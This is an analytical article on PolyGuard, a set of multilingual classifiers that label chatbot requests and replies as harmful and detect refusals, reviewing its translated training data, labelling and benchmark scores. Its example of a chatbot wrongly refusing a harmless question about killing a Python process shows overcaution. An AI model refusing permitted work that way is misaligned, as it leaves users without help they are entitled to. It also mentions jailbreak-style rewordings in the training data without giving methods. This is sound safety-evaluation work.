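# PolyGuard: safety moderation models and data for seventeen languages

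## What PolyGuard does and why it was built

PolyGuard is a family of three classifiers that check conversations between people and AI chatbots for unsafe content in 17 languages. Each model reads a user's request and the chatbot's reply, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presented the models and the data used to train and test them. Priyanshu Kumar and Devansh Jain of Carnegie Mellon University contributed equally, and their co-authors are Akhila Yerukola, Liwei Jiang, Himanshu Beniwal, Thomas Hartvigsen and Maarten Sap. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted the paper the same year.

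The group released the *PolyGuard* collection in April 2025 under the account name ToxicityPrompts on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The collection includes three models that anyone can download: PolyGuard-Qwen (about 7 billion parameters), PolyGuard-Ministral (8 billion) and PolyGuard-Smol (0.5 billion). It also includes PolyGuardMix, a training set of 1.91 million samples, and PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 samples. Most of the data are machine translations from English. The seventeen languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai.

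An unrelated dataset has the same name. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled its test cases from the safety policies of eight domains, such as finance and law, for their NeurIPS conference paper *PolyGuard*.

### Guard models before PolyGuard

A guard model is a classifier that sits outside a chatbot and labels the text going in and out as safe or unsafe. It can check a user's request before the chatbot starts to write, and the reply before the user sees it. The operator decides what happens next. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a newer guard from the company Astroware AI, lists the usual options for a request: allow it, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. Chatbots are also trained to refuse harmful requests, so a guard is a second layer. It is convenient because an operator can update it without changing the chatbot.

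Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern. Until then, a company that wanted such a filter could borrow tools made for moderating online posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that these were a poor fit because each tool enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI system answers. Llama Guard is itself a language model, with 7 billion parameters. Its input contains a written list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. In one example from the paper, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from the zoo is unsafe.

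Those two labels don't show whether the chatbot did what the user wanted. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave the example "How to kill a Python process?" A reply that gives the right command is harmless, and so is one that declines to give instructions for violence, but only the first helps the programmer. The team tested whether harm labels could replace refusal labels by counting a reply as a refusal whenever Llama Guard 2 marked it safe. This scored 64.1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms into one number from 0 to 100. GPT-4, asked directly about refusals, scored 98.1. WildGuard therefore detects refusals as a separate task. The team also published WildGuardMix, the 92,000 labelled English examples later translated for PolyGuard. Liwei Jiang worked on both projects.

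### The gap outside English

A guard built on a multilingual language model can read other languages to some extent, but if nearly all its safety training examples are in English, its ability to recognize harm may not carry over to them. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four guards on English safety datasets and on translations of them. On one dataset, MD-Judge had an F1 of 84.6 in English and 35.3 in the other languages. Llama Guard 3, which Meta had trained on multilingual data, dropped much less, from 68.8 to 63.7. A third guard, Aegis-Defensive, did worse in languages with less available text, scoring 85.0 in English, 77.9 in a middle group that included Korean and Arabic, and 66.7 in Bengali and Swahili. The team used Google Translate, so translation errors may explain part of the drop.

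*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by PolyGuard's lead authors, measured how much rude or abusive text 62 language models produce. It used a sample of 425,000 prompts collected mostly from web text in 17 languages (PolyGuard's list, with Indonesian in place of Thai). Toxicity rose slightly as language resources fell. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.197 in the best-resourced languages to 0.216 in the least-resourced ones.

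Newer work finds that the gap in chatbot safety between English and other languages is sometimes small and sometimes reversed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages are only slightly weaker than in English, by an amount that varies with the type of harm. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations. Of these configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok.

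In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems, including two current multilingual guards, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling hateful messages from harmless ones that look similar. One system both missed the most harm and raised the most false alarms in the same language. So there is still a reason to build better multilingual guards, even if chatbots' own safety training varies less across languages than it once seemed to.

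Kumar and colleagues criticized existing guards because some covered only a few languages, some detected only toxicity, and most gave only a single safe-or-unsafe label. PolyGuard covers the eight languages that Llama Guard 3 supports and adds Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Swedish. These are mostly languages with plenty of training text. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because they lacked multilingual models good enough to extend their method to them. PolyGuard therefore does not cover Bengali or Swahili, the languages in which Yang and colleagues found Aegis-Defensive weakest.

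### What goes in and what comes out

PolyGuard takes as input a fixed instruction, the user's request and the chatbot's reply. The instruction, which appears in full on the *PolyGuard* model card, is to make the three judgements and name any violated policies from a list of 14 hazard categories. The categories follow Llama Guard 3. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added the last. PolyGuard's instruction contains only the category names, so the descriptions here condense those on the model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*.

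| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | Violence against people or animals, including terrorism |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | Fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking, threats |
| S3 | Sex Crimes | Trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child Exploitation | Sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | False statements likely to injure a living person's reputation |
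| S6 | Specialized Advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal information that could endanger someone |
| S8 | Intellectual Property | Possible violations of others' rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives |
| S10 | Hate | Text that demeans people for traits such as race, religion or disability |
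| S11 | Self-Harm | Suicide, self-injury, disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual Content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse | Misuse of the tool with which a chatbot runs code |

Some of these categories are broader than the word "harmful" suggests. Read literally, S6 covers ordinary medical and legal advice, which would matter a lot to anyone running a health chatbot.

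The output is five lines of text: harmful request, request safety violations, response refusal, harmful response, and response safety violations. The two violations lines contain either "None" or a list of categories, and the other three contain yes or no.

In the model card's sample pair, the request is "How to rob a bank?" and the reply recommends studying the security, organizing a crew with a good getaway driver and then hitting the bank. The card gives no sample output, so the first column of results below illustrates what a correct one would contain. The other two columns are also illustrations, one in which the chatbot declines the bank question and one in which it wrongly declines WildGuard's question about the Python process.

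| Output line | Bank robbery, reply gives a plan | Bank robbery, reply declines | Python process, reply declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | yes | yes | no |
| Request safety violations | S2 | S2 | None |
| Response refusal | no | yes | yes |
| Harmful response | yes | no | no |
| Response safety violations | S2 | None | None |

(S2 covers theft. A robbery at gunpoint could fall under S1 as well.)

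The two bank cases look identical with the request label alone, although the chatbot failed in one and behaved well in the other. The second and third cases look identical with only the two labels on the reply, although the chatbot was right to refuse the robber and wrong to refuse the programmer. The unhelpful answer to the programmer would look the same as a helpful one without the refusal label.

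The operator decides how to combine the labels. Mozilla.ai's *PolyGuard* documentation describes one way, used in a software library that gives different guards a common interface. The library marks an exchange as invalid if either the request or the reply is harmful, and it reports the refusal label without acting on it, so the second bank case fails even though the chatbot refused. An operator can also leave the reply blank to screen a request before the chatbot answers. If the library can't find either harm label in the output, it treats the exchange as unsafe.

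### How to read a guard's scores

Suppose 1,000 requests reach a chatbot, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. Guard A flags 95 of the harmful ones but also 180 harmless ones. Guard B is more cautious about raising an alarm, and flags 80 harmful and 27 harmless requests. Four measures describe the difference:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. For A it is 95 / 100, or 95%.
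- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. A flagged 275 requests in all, so its precision is 95 / 275, or 34.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. For A it is 180 / 900, or 20%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high. For A it is 50.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

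| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 34.5% | 74.8% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| F1 | 50.7 | 77.3 |

Recall alone is a misleading basis for choosing a guard. Guard A misses almost no harmful requests, but it blocks one in five harmless ones, and nearly two thirds of its alarms are false. The same measures work for detecting refusals, with "refusal" replacing "harmful" as the label to detect.

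F1 also depends on the mix of items in the test. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful and each guard kept its recall and false positive rate, A would score 88.4 and B 87.4, reversing their order. On a test with no harmless items, a tendency to flag too much doesn't lower the score. Yang and colleagues saw this with XSafety, a dataset that contains only unsafe prompts. Aegis-Defensive scored higher there in other languages (73.1) than in English (67.6), the reverse of its results on the other datasets. This is probably because it tends to flag text in low-resource languages whether or not the text is harmful.

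PolyGuardPrompts has the opposite mix, at least for replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a later guard tested on the benchmark, reports that 16.6% of the replies are unsafe. That guard wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe replies and missed about 7% of the unsafe ones. Because safe replies are much more common, it produced 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses.

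## Building the training and test data

About 1.47 million samples in PolyGuard's training set, PolyGuardMix, are WildGuardMix's English training examples and machine translations of them. Another 0.43 million are real conversations between people and chatbots. Kumar and colleagues mixed synthetic and real conversations because they expected more varied data to produce a better classifier. The benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, consists only of WildGuardMix's test examples and their translations.

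### Where the conversations come from

Most of WildGuardMix is synthetic. Rao and colleagues used language models to write harmful requests about topics such as privacy, misinformation and malicious uses. They added harmless requests that look harmful or touch on sensitive subjects. They also reworded many requests of both kinds as jailbreaks, combining two to seven tricks from real users' conversations to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many requests come with two replies, one from a model told to comply and one from a model told to refuse. These pairs are useful because a guard can't label both replies correctly by looking at the request alone.

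The English training set has 86,759 items: 48,783 requests on their own and 37,976 requests with a reply. Astroware AI, which later trained a guard on PolyGuardMix, counted its rows in *HaloGuard 2.0*. There are 1,910,372, of which 830,180 have no reply. The lone requests in WildGuardMix explain almost all of these gaps. If every English item appears once in each of the 17 languages, the training set breaks down like this:

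| Source | Rows | With a reply | Without a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, 17 languages | 1,474,903 | 645,592 | 829,311 |
| In-the-wild data (the remainder) | 435,469 | 434,600 | 869 |
| PolyGuardMix | 1,910,372 | 1,080,192 | 830,180 |

Real conversations are therefore only 23% of the rows but 40% of the examples from which a guard can learn to judge replies.

The real conversations come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations with various chatbots, and WildChat, a set of ChatGPT logs. The two most common hazard categories in these conversations are sex crimes and sexual content, while in WildGuardMix, the source of the synthetic data, they are non-violent crimes and hate. The difference is unsurprising because researchers choose how many synthetic requests to write about each harm, while real logs reflect what people asked for.

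PolyGuardPrompts has 29,325 items, exactly the total for 1,725 English test items that each appear in 17 languages. That total doesn't include any natural multilingual conversations, although *HaloGuard 2.0* says the benchmark also contains them. Astroware AI confirmed that none of the benchmark's request-and-reply pairs appears in PolyGuardMix.

The benchmark contains only 1,725 different exchanges, each presented in 17 languages, so a labelling mistake in one English item appears 17 times. Of the English items, 1,709 have a harm label for the reply, and 16.6% of those replies are unsafe, so every score for harmful replies depends on about 284 distinct unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues had earlier argued that toxicity tests translated from English underestimate how much toxic text models produce. Their argument concerned chatbots rather than guards, but it's a reason to doubt that a translated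 benchmark captures how people write harmful requests in Thai or Czech.

### Translating the text

To keep costs down, the team translated the training data with open-weight models. These models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the team's program cut each text into chunks, translated each separately and joined the results. A model translating one chunk therefore can't use the rest of the text to resolve an ambiguous word or pronoun.

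TowerInstruct-7B, a language model specialized in translation, handled the nine languages it supports: Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. NLLB-3.3B, from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, covers many more languages and handled Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two models by having both translate the 1,725 English test items. GPT-4o rated each translation as entirely correct, almost correct with a few errors, or bad. For requests, TowerInstruct had fewer bad translations than NLLB in all nine languages it supports, and more entirely correct ones in all but Spanish. The gap was widest in Chinese, where GPT-4o rated 1,202 of TowerInstruct's translations entirely correct and 162 bad, against 636 and 401 for NLLB. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, GPT-4o rated 1,691 of its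 request translations bad, compared with 69 of NLLB's.

The results for replies were more mixed. These are GPT-4o's counts for some of the languages, each out of 1,725:

| Language | TowerInstruct, entirely correct | TowerInstruct, bad | NLLB, entirely correct | NLLB, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 822 | 174 | 153 | 424 |
| Spanish | 583 | 85 | 858 | 441 |
| Italian | 529 | 92 | 809 | 350 |
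| Korean | 707 | 101 | 721 | 84 |
| Hindi | 6 | 1,718 | 1,286 | 28 |

Across the nine languages TowerInstruct supports, NLLB got more replies entirely right (44% against 34%) but also more badly wrong (13% against 6%). NLLB had more entirely correct replies in every language except Chinese, and more bad ones in every language except Korean. The paper's statement that TowerInstruct "consistently outperforms" NLLB in these languages is therefore too strong.

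TowerInstruct was still a reasonable choice. A small grammatical error seldom changes whether a text is harmful, but a translation that loses the meaning trains the guard on a label that no longer fits. However, even in the languages TowerInstruct supports, about two thirds of its replies contained at least one error, as judged by GPT-4o.

The team used a more careful and expensive method for the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote a first translation, looked for possible errors in it and then revised it. The counts above don't cover these translations, so the paper's evidence for their quality comes from its human check.

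### Deciding what counts as harmful

WildGuardMix already had yes-or-no labels for all three of PolyGuard's judgements, but its harm categories didn't match PolyGuard's 14. Matching the two lists by hand would have meant discarding most of the data. When Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PL-Guard* to build a Polish guard model, they found no WildGuard counterpart for non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation or indiscriminate weapons, and kept only about 8,000 training items.

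Kumar and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each relabel the English text, both using Llama Guard 3's instructions. Where the two models disagreed, the team settled the label using the existing WildGuardMix labels and a third model, Llama-3.1-405B. They then copied the final labels to every translation.

This procedure favours flagging, because Llama-3.1-405B tended to find violations when the other two models disagreed. Suppose that GPT-4o flags 30 texts out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 flags 25, with 20 flagged by both. They disagree on 15 texts. If Llama-3.1-405B flags 12 of those, the final total is 32, more than either model flagged by itself. In the actual data, the combined labels also contain more violations than either model's labels. A guard trained on them will probably miss less harm but raise more false alarms on borderline text.

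The developers of Qwen3Guard, a more recent multilingual guard, settled disagreements differently. They combined several models' labels by voting and used a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Voting prevents a single model's leaning from deciding all the disputed cases.

The yes-or-no labels in the benchmark probably lean less towards flagging, because people assigned the original labels. Three annotators judged each WildGuardMix test item, and the majority decided. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that 16.7% of replies in its copy of the English test set are unsafe, almost the same share as in PolyGuardPrompts, so relabelling seems to have changed little there. GPT-4 assigned the original labels to WildGuardMix's synthetic training replies. When Rao and colleagues audited 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 92%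 of the time for request harm and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for response harm.

GPT-4o alone labelled the in-the-wild data. The team left out Llama Guard 3 because it performed poorly on multilingual text. That is sensible, but it left this set of more than 400,000 samples without a second model to correct GPT-4o's mistakes.

Copying labels saves money, and it also means the translated part of PolyGuardMix has the same proportion of harmful examples in every language. A guard therefore can't learn from that part to treat Arabic or Thai script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes this shortcut, in which a non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score. In the in-the-wild data, the proportion of harmful examples may differ between languages.

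The method also assumes that a text's label still applies after translation. A translator can soften a threat or turn a harmless idiom into a violent one. Even an accurate translation may need a different label where laws or customs differ. For example, someone asking where to buy cannabis is asking about a crime in some countries but a legal purchase in others. Translated English requests are also unlikely to contain many of the slurs, scams and political disputes specific to countries where people speak the other languages.

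*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a pipeline that deals with part of this problem. It adapts examples to the target culture, translates them, then translates them back into English and compares the back-translation's safety label with the original's. This can catch a translation that turns an unsafe text into a safe one, but it doesn't test whether speakers of the language would agree with the original English label.

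### What the human annotators checked

People checked only a small sample of the translations that the PolyGuard paper's abstract calls "human-verified". Kumar and colleagues drew 50 items in each of the 16 languages other than English, balancing each sample between training and test data, harmful and harmless labels, and requests and replies. Three annotators judged each item, for a total of 2,400 annotations. The 191 annotators were recruited through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and had to be native or fluent speakers of English and the target language.

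The annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100 and then marked both the English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The paper reports an average translation score of 81.15, although its per-language figures average 80.8. Japanese had the lowest score (76.4) and Hindi the highest (84.7).

For the safety labels, the team calculated agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

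α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half of all labels are "harmful", two people labelling at random will disagree about half the time. In that case, an alpha of 0.46 means two annotators disagree on 27% of items, since 1 − 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.46.

The paper reports two very different values of alpha:

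- Agreement between the majority label for the English text and the majority label for its translation averages 0.94. By the same calculation, an alpha of 0.96, the figure for seven of the languages, means that about one item in 50 changed label. Japanese had the lowest value, 0.76, or about six items in 50.
- Agreement among the three annotators on whether a text is harmful averages 0.46 according to the paper's text. Its per-language figures average only about 0.41, at which two annotators would disagree on about 30% of items, and none is above 0.48.

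Translation seldom changed an annotator's verdict, but annotators often disagreed with one another. The figure of 0.94 is also somewhat inflated, because the same people judged both versions of a text, and someone who has just marked the English as harmful is likely to mark the translation the same way.

Low agreement is common in safety labeling. When Rao and colleagues collected labels for the English test set, agreement on a similar scale (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 for request harm and 0.50 for response harm, though it reached 0.72 for refusals. But Krasnodębska and colleagues got an alpha of 0.92 from three annotators on 100 Polish items. Their annotators had judged chatbot output professionally and worked from guidelines with examples for each category. They also started from labels suggested by Llama Guard, which may have made their answers more alike. Some of the disagreement in PolyGuard's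 check may therefore come from the lack of shared rules, and some from texts that are hard to judge under any rules.

A sample of fifty items can expose a translation system that fails completely, as TowerInstruct did in Hindi, but it is too small to rank the languages reliably or find uncommon errors. If translation had made the labels wrong for 5% of the items in a language, a random sample of 50 would include none of those items about 8% of the time. The balancing also divides each sample into small groups, so each language's sample has only about six harmful replies from the training data.

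Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the annotators' majority matched the dataset's label, which is the more direct test of the labelling panel. Krasnodębska and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind for Polish, in which one annotator reviewed samples from PolyGuardMix (apparently 75, judging by the percentages). The annotator rated 91% of the samples highly fluent. The dataset's safety labels scored an F1 of 81.3 against the annotator's, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. The labels are useful, but a guard that reproduced them perfectly would still disagree with this reviewer fairly often.

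The fluency result is harder to interpret. Krasnodębska and colleagues rated only 69% of their own Polish translations of WildGuardMix as highly fluent, and suggested that PolyGuardMix did better because large language models translated it. But PolyGuardMix's Polish training translations came from NLLB, a dedicated translation model. The PolyGuardMix sample may also have included real Polish conversations, which needed no translation.

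### Removing the poor translations

Many of the training translations contain errors, and removing the worst ones would be an obvious improvement. Having GPT-4o rate the whole training set would have cost too much, so Kumar and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model to predict its ratings, using 60,346 rated translations for training and 25,863 for validation. GPT-4o had rated 62% of the validation translations entirely correct, 30% almost correct and 8% bad. The Qwen2.5 model gave the same rating 82% of the time. It was less reliable on bad translations. It identified 73% of those GPT-4o had rated bad, and 30% of the translations it rated bad had a better rating from GPT-4o.

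The team kept only samples that this classifier judged accurate in both the request and the reply, then retrained two of the guards. The Qwen model performed worse on most test datasets, while the Ministral model improved.

The paper's hypothesis for the Qwen result is that noisy training text resembles the text in many safety tests. Toxic writing online is often messy, and filters for web data tend to remove it as low quality, so a guard trained on clumsy translations might handle it better. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Ministral improved after the same filtering. Removing samples also makes the training set smaller and may change its balance of languages and topics. With only one run per evaluation, some of the difference could be chance. The experiment gives no clear reason to filter the data or to leave it unfiltered.

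### Limits of the data

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation can change how toxic or dangerous a text is, through mistakes or invented content. They also warn that the models on the labelling panel may have passed on their own biases. Using several models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 14 hazard categories may leave out some harms, and other people might divide harms differently.

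The last limitation listed in PolyGuard is the absence of low-resource languages. Adding them would be easy, but copied labels are of little use without a competent translation. If the dataset had used TowerInstruct's Hindi replies, 1,718 of 1,725 labels would have been attached to bad translations.

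## Training the classifiers and comparing them with other guards

Kumar and colleagues made PolyGuard by fine-tuning three general-purpose chat models on PolyGuardMix. PolyGuard-Qwen is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and PolyGuard-Smol on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. PolyGuard-Ministral is based on Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, from Mistral. These models could already process many languages, so the training mainly had to teach them the classification task.

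The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Where the original model has a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned one uses

W + (α / r) × B × A

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling constant unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. PolyGuard uses a rank of 8 and an α of 16, which doubles the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix contains 16 million weights, but at rank 8 its B and A together contain only 64,000.

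Training took one pass through the data on eight Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. It used a learning rate of 0.0002 and updated the models' weights after every 128 examples, for a total of about 14,900 updates. Each example could be up to 8,192 tokens (word pieces) long. Many university labs could repeat this modest setup.

### Translated data, real conversations or both

To find out whether the real conversations helped, the team trained each model three times: on the translated WildGuardMix data alone, on the in-the-wild data alone, and on both. They then tested every version on PolyGuardPrompts and two collections of other groups' datasets: a multilingual suite scored by F1, and a set of tests chosen by the company Patronus AI and scored by recall.

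| Model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Multilingual suite | Patronus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Qwen | In-the-wild | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Qwen | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| Ministral | In-the-wild | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| Ministral | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Smol | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
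| Smol | In-the-wild | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| Smol | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

The paper describes the PolyGuardPrompts figures as average F1 scores, but they match the mean of seven measures, four of which assess how well the model names hazard categories.

The evidence is weak for Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that combining translated data with real conversations makes the models more robust across data from different sources. Models trained only on real conversations score about 20 points lower on PolyGuardPrompts, so the translated data are clearly necessary for that benchmark. But adding real conversations to the translated data changes little. For Qwen, it lowers the score by 1.2 points on PolyGuardPrompts and raises it by 0.3 on the multilingual suite and 1.5 on the Patronus tests. Ministral gains 0.01 and 0.2 points on the latter two, and does better on both when trained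 on real conversations alone. Only Smol benefits much, gaining 4 points of recall on the Patronus tests.

The team ran each evaluation once, so the results don't show how much the scores would change if the models were retrained with a different random seed. A difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. The Patronus scores are also a weak guide because those tests contain only unsafe items, so Ministral's 85.76 could come from more accurate classification or from a greater tendency to flag everything.

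When trained on the in-the-wild set of real conversations, the two larger models did at least as well on the outside tests as when trained on the translated set, which has more than three times as many rows. This result favours the real conversations more than the paper's conclusion does. Adding these conversations produced the biggest gain on ToxicChat, a dataset of requests to a public chatbot. LMSYS, the group behind ToxicChat, also collected the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in PolyGuardMix, so the training data closely resemble that test. The paper doesn't mention a check for prompts that appear in both.

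### Results on PolyGuardPrompts

The 2025 comparison with other guards includes five open-weight guards and three commercial services. Four of the open guards are the ones Yang and colleagues had tested: Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Aegis-Defensive, a version of Llama Guard trained further on the Aegis safety dataset. The fifth, DuoGuard, is similar in size to PolyGuard-Smol. The commercial services are OpenAI's Omni Moderation, Google's text moderation service and Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw also helped fund the PolyGuard research.

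Only the open guards took the PolyGuardPrompts test. Their F1 scores were:

| Guard | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.12 | 74.08 | 83.59 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 86.02 | 73.75 | 84.45 |
| PolyGuard-Smol | 83.76 | 66.82 | 81.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.98 | 65.74 | – |
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.45 | – | – |
| DuoGuard | 62.59 | 37.99 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.87 | 63.62 | – |
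| MD-Judge | 43.54 | 49.12 | – |

PolyGuard-Qwen leads Llama Guard 3 by 19 points on requests and 8 on replies. Some of that lead arises because PolyGuard's training data and this benchmark have the same source, the same styles of jailbreak and the same conventions about what counts as harmful. A guard that uses different conventions loses points whenever it disagrees with the benchmark's labels, even where a reasonable person might agree with the guard.

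PolyGuard-Smol's results suggest that a guard's familiarity with the kind of data it is tested on matters a lot. With half a billion parameters, Smol beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by almost 16 points on requests in PolyGuard's own benchmark. But it trails by 11 points (63.00 against 73.98) on the non-English version of OpenAI's moderation dataset, which neither guard's developers built.

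The comparison on replies also put some rival guards at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues wrote that these guards did not explicitly support judging replies, so they gave each one the request and the reply together. But a guard such as DuoGuard expects a single piece of text. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot declines, the combined text still contains the dangerous request, and the guard may flag it. Llama Guard, however, does judge replies, as Krasnodębska and colleagues point out. The PolyGuard paper doesn't make clear whether Kumar's team used Llama Guard's own instruction for judging replies, which might have raised its score.

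The benchmark has only about 284 distinct unsafe replies, which also adds uncertainty. If a guard makes the same decision in every language and catches 75% of these replies, the standard error of its recall is about 2.6 points. An 8-point lead is probably real, but the third of a point between PolyGuard-Qwen and PolyGuard-Ministral is too small to show which is better.

Llama Guard 3 is the only competing guard that uses the same list of hazard categories as PolyGuard, so the team also compared the categories the two assigned, using two measures. Exact match gives credit only if the guard lists exactly the right categories. Jaccard similarity gives partial credit by dividing the number of categories in both the guard's list and the correct list by the number in either. If the right answer is S2 and S7 and the guard lists only S2, exact match is 0 and Jaccard similarity is one half.

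On requests, PolyGuard-Qwen matched the full list of categories 80.87% of the time, compared with 71.98% for Llama Guard 3. On replies, Llama Guard 3 was slightly ahead on exact match (87.24% against 86.67%) and slightly behind on Jaccard similarity (88.37 against 88.79). The paper attributes this to Llama Guard 3 usually naming a single category while PolyGuard often names several. The reply scores overstate how well both models do, because about 83% of the replies in the benchmark are safe and a program that always printed "None" would get roughly that share right.

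### Results on the multilingual suite

The suite has four datasets, each with an English and a non-English part. RTP-LX contains prompts rated for toxicity. OpenAI's moderation dataset contains English text labelled for problems such as hate, violence and self-harm, which was translated into other languages with Google Translate. XSafety and MultiJail contain prompts meant to get unsafe answers from a chatbot.

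Some XSafety and MultiJail prompts are harmless in themselves, so Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which were unsafe. It did this twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of Aegis. The suite's overall average includes both sets of labels, which gives XSafety and MultiJail eight of its twelve scores. The table shows F1 for some of the systems, with the Llama Guard 3 version of the labels for those two datasets:

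| Dataset | PolyGuard-Qwen | Aegis-Defensive | Llama Guard 3 | Google | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX, English | 91.34 | 84.23 | 48.51 | 90.44 | 97.09 |
| RTP-LX, other | 83.21 | 83.21 | 44.87 | 83.21 | 81.97 |
| OpenAI moderation, English | 74.39 | 71.13 | 78.73 | 59.64 | 69.40 |
| OpenAI moderation, other | 69.51 | 59.22 | 73.98 | 53.89 | 64.19 |
| XSafety, English | 72.07 | 66.59 | 60.84 | 50.44 | 27.64 |
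| XSafety, other | 35.33 | 35.47 | 25.70 | 41.84 | 6.64 |
| MultiJail, English | 93.93 | 90.91 | 79.92 | 83.14 | 53.79 |
| MultiJail, other | 86.44 | 79.52 | 78.14 | 80.85 | 45.37 |
| Average of all twelve scores | 74.88 | 70.54 | 61.03 | 67.38 | 48.73 |

PolyGuard-Qwen has the best average, and PolyGuard-Ministral comes second with 73.87. PolyGuard-Smol's 70.36 is just below Aegis-Defensive.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that PolyGuard lost to Perspective API on RTP-LX and to Google on XSafety. They suggested that PolyGuard was at a disadvantage because it was trained on longer texts than the short prompts in those datasets. Perspective API wins only on the English half of RTP-LX. On the other half, PolyGuard-Qwen, Aegis-Defensive and Google all score exactly 83.21, an odd coincidence that the paper doesn't explain. PolyGuard also loses on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where Llama Guard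 3 scores more than 4 points higher than PolyGuard-Qwen both in English and in other languages.

Every guard scores low on XSafety outside English. PolyGuard-Qwen gets 35.33 with one set of labels and 37.13 with the other, compared with 41.84 and 44.79 for Google. These scores are not a measure of how much harm a guard misses. Yang and colleagues treated every XSafety prompt as unsafe, and in their test Aegis-Defensive scored 73.12 outside English, about twice its score here. Llama Guard 3 fell only from 42.65 in English to 39.38 in other languages in their test, but from 60.84 to 25.70 in this one. The relabelling therefore probably explains much of the drop here.

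GPT-4o's role also gives PolyGuard an advantage, because the same model helped label PolyGuard's training data. On XSafety and MultiJail, a guard that has learned to label as GPT-4o does gets credit for matching it even where GPT-4o is wrong. RTP-LX and OpenAI's moderation dataset came with their own labels, so they provide a cleaner test. PolyGuard-Qwen still has the highest average across the four scores on those two datasets, but only narrowly, at 79.6 against 78.2 for Perspective API, 76.0 for OpenAI's service and 74.4 for Aegis-Defensive.

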